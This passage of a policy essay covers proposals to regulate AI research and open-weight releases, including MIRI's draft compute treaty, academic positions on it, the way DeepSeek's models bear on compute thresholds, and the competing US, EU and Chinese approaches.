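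### Proposals to restrict research itself

Some safety researchers want the law to restrict research as well as releases. In November 2025 MIRI's technical governance team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would have a coalition led by the United States and China track AI chips and ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in SB 1047. It would also outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. MIRI conceded that governments did not yet have the political will for this.

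The ban on research follows from the limit on computing. Suppose new methods halve the computing needed for a given result every year. After t years, a training run at the legal limit would achieve as much as a run of

10²⁴ × 2ᵗ operations

does today. After seven years that is 1.28 × 10²⁶, more than the threshold in SB 1047, even if everyone obeys the limit. The rate is invented, but any steady improvement would eventually defeat a fixed limit, so MIRI's plan has to slow the improvement too.

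For academics, this would be a much bigger change than any law on releases. Making training more efficient is an ordinary subject for a NeurIPS paper, and researchers in the 2019 survey felt most strongly about sharing methods. Officials would also have to decide which safety research to allow. The interpretability paper that inspired H3 was meant to help people understand models, but it also helped others design a more efficient one.

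Academics were arguing against such controls before MIRI's draft appeared. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argued that trying to stop AI from spreading would require intrusive enforcement, concentrate power, and leave society fragile if the controls failed. They would rather strengthen defences against misuse. Their approach is convincing if dangers grow gradually enough for people to learn from early accidents, but less so if the first serious failure could be irreversible, as MIRI fears.

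Other academics accept a ban in principle. In October 2025 Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Signing it did not mean endorsing MIRI's particular limits, and a prohibition on building such a system could leave much more research legal than MIRI's draft would.

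### How Chinese open models changed the argument

Opponents of SB 1047 warned in 2024 that it could let China take the lead in AI. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 made the warning more concrete. By 2026, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* described Chinese laboratories as tending to publish their weights, while many American ones did not. An American ban on open releases would therefore leave people free to download Chinese models, and might make American researchers more dependent on them.

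DeepSeek's models also exposed a weakness in the computing thresholds. The company's technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1, says that each token used 37 billion weights and that training covered 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the main stage of training took

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

V3's training compute was about a third of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and about 3% of the level in SB 1047 and SB 53. EU officials can still classify a model below their threshold as a systemic risk, but California's threshold would exclude it. Newsom's worry about smaller models was therefore reasonable. MIRI's limit would have stopped V3, but only if China had joined the agreement.

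American policy moved towards openness. President Trump cancelled Biden's executive order in January 2025, and his AI Action Plan that July said the country needed "leading open models founded on American values". The plan treated open models mainly as a way to compete with China, whereas the 2023 joint statement had defended openness as a way to allow scrutiny. The plan's approach could preserve academics' access to weights, but its argument would no longer support openness if officials decided that American weights helped China more than the United States.

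Özcan and colleagues report that China's 2023 measures for generative AI apply to both open and closed models, but focus more on content, intellectual property and users' rights than on testing for unexpected abilities. Some Chinese developers have voluntarily done more than the measures require. Z.AI, for example, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety tests. Licences are a poor substitute for law in either country. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes.

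People who now want limits disagree about how strict they should be. Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels research organisation, would allow an advanced model's release only with credible evidence that its developer had dealt with the risks. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas NTIA had put it on those who wanted restrictions. Toh and Jain, of the SAFE AI Foundation, would ban public downloads of the most capable models, because they think tests of an original model reveal little about the altered versions people make from it.

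Under their scheme, people could use simple educational models anonymously, but researchers working with stronger ones might have to register and have their use recorded. A university laboratory might tolerate these conditions, but they could exclude an independent researcher or a student in a country whose institutions the regulator doesn't know.

Toh and Jain say Anthropic and OpenAI favour closed models at the frontier, while Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face favour open ones. These positions match what the companies sell. Anthropic and OpenAI charge for access to their models, Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Hugging Face hosts open models. But OpenAI has also released an open model, gpt-oss. And a company that keeps its own models closed isn't necessarily asking the government to ban open ones.

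Academics remain divided, but they still work together. Narayanan, Alondra Nelson and Marietje Schaake, who signed the 2023 statement for openness, served as senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* alongside Hinton and Russell. The report makes no policy recommendations, so they could assess the evidence together without agreeing on a law.
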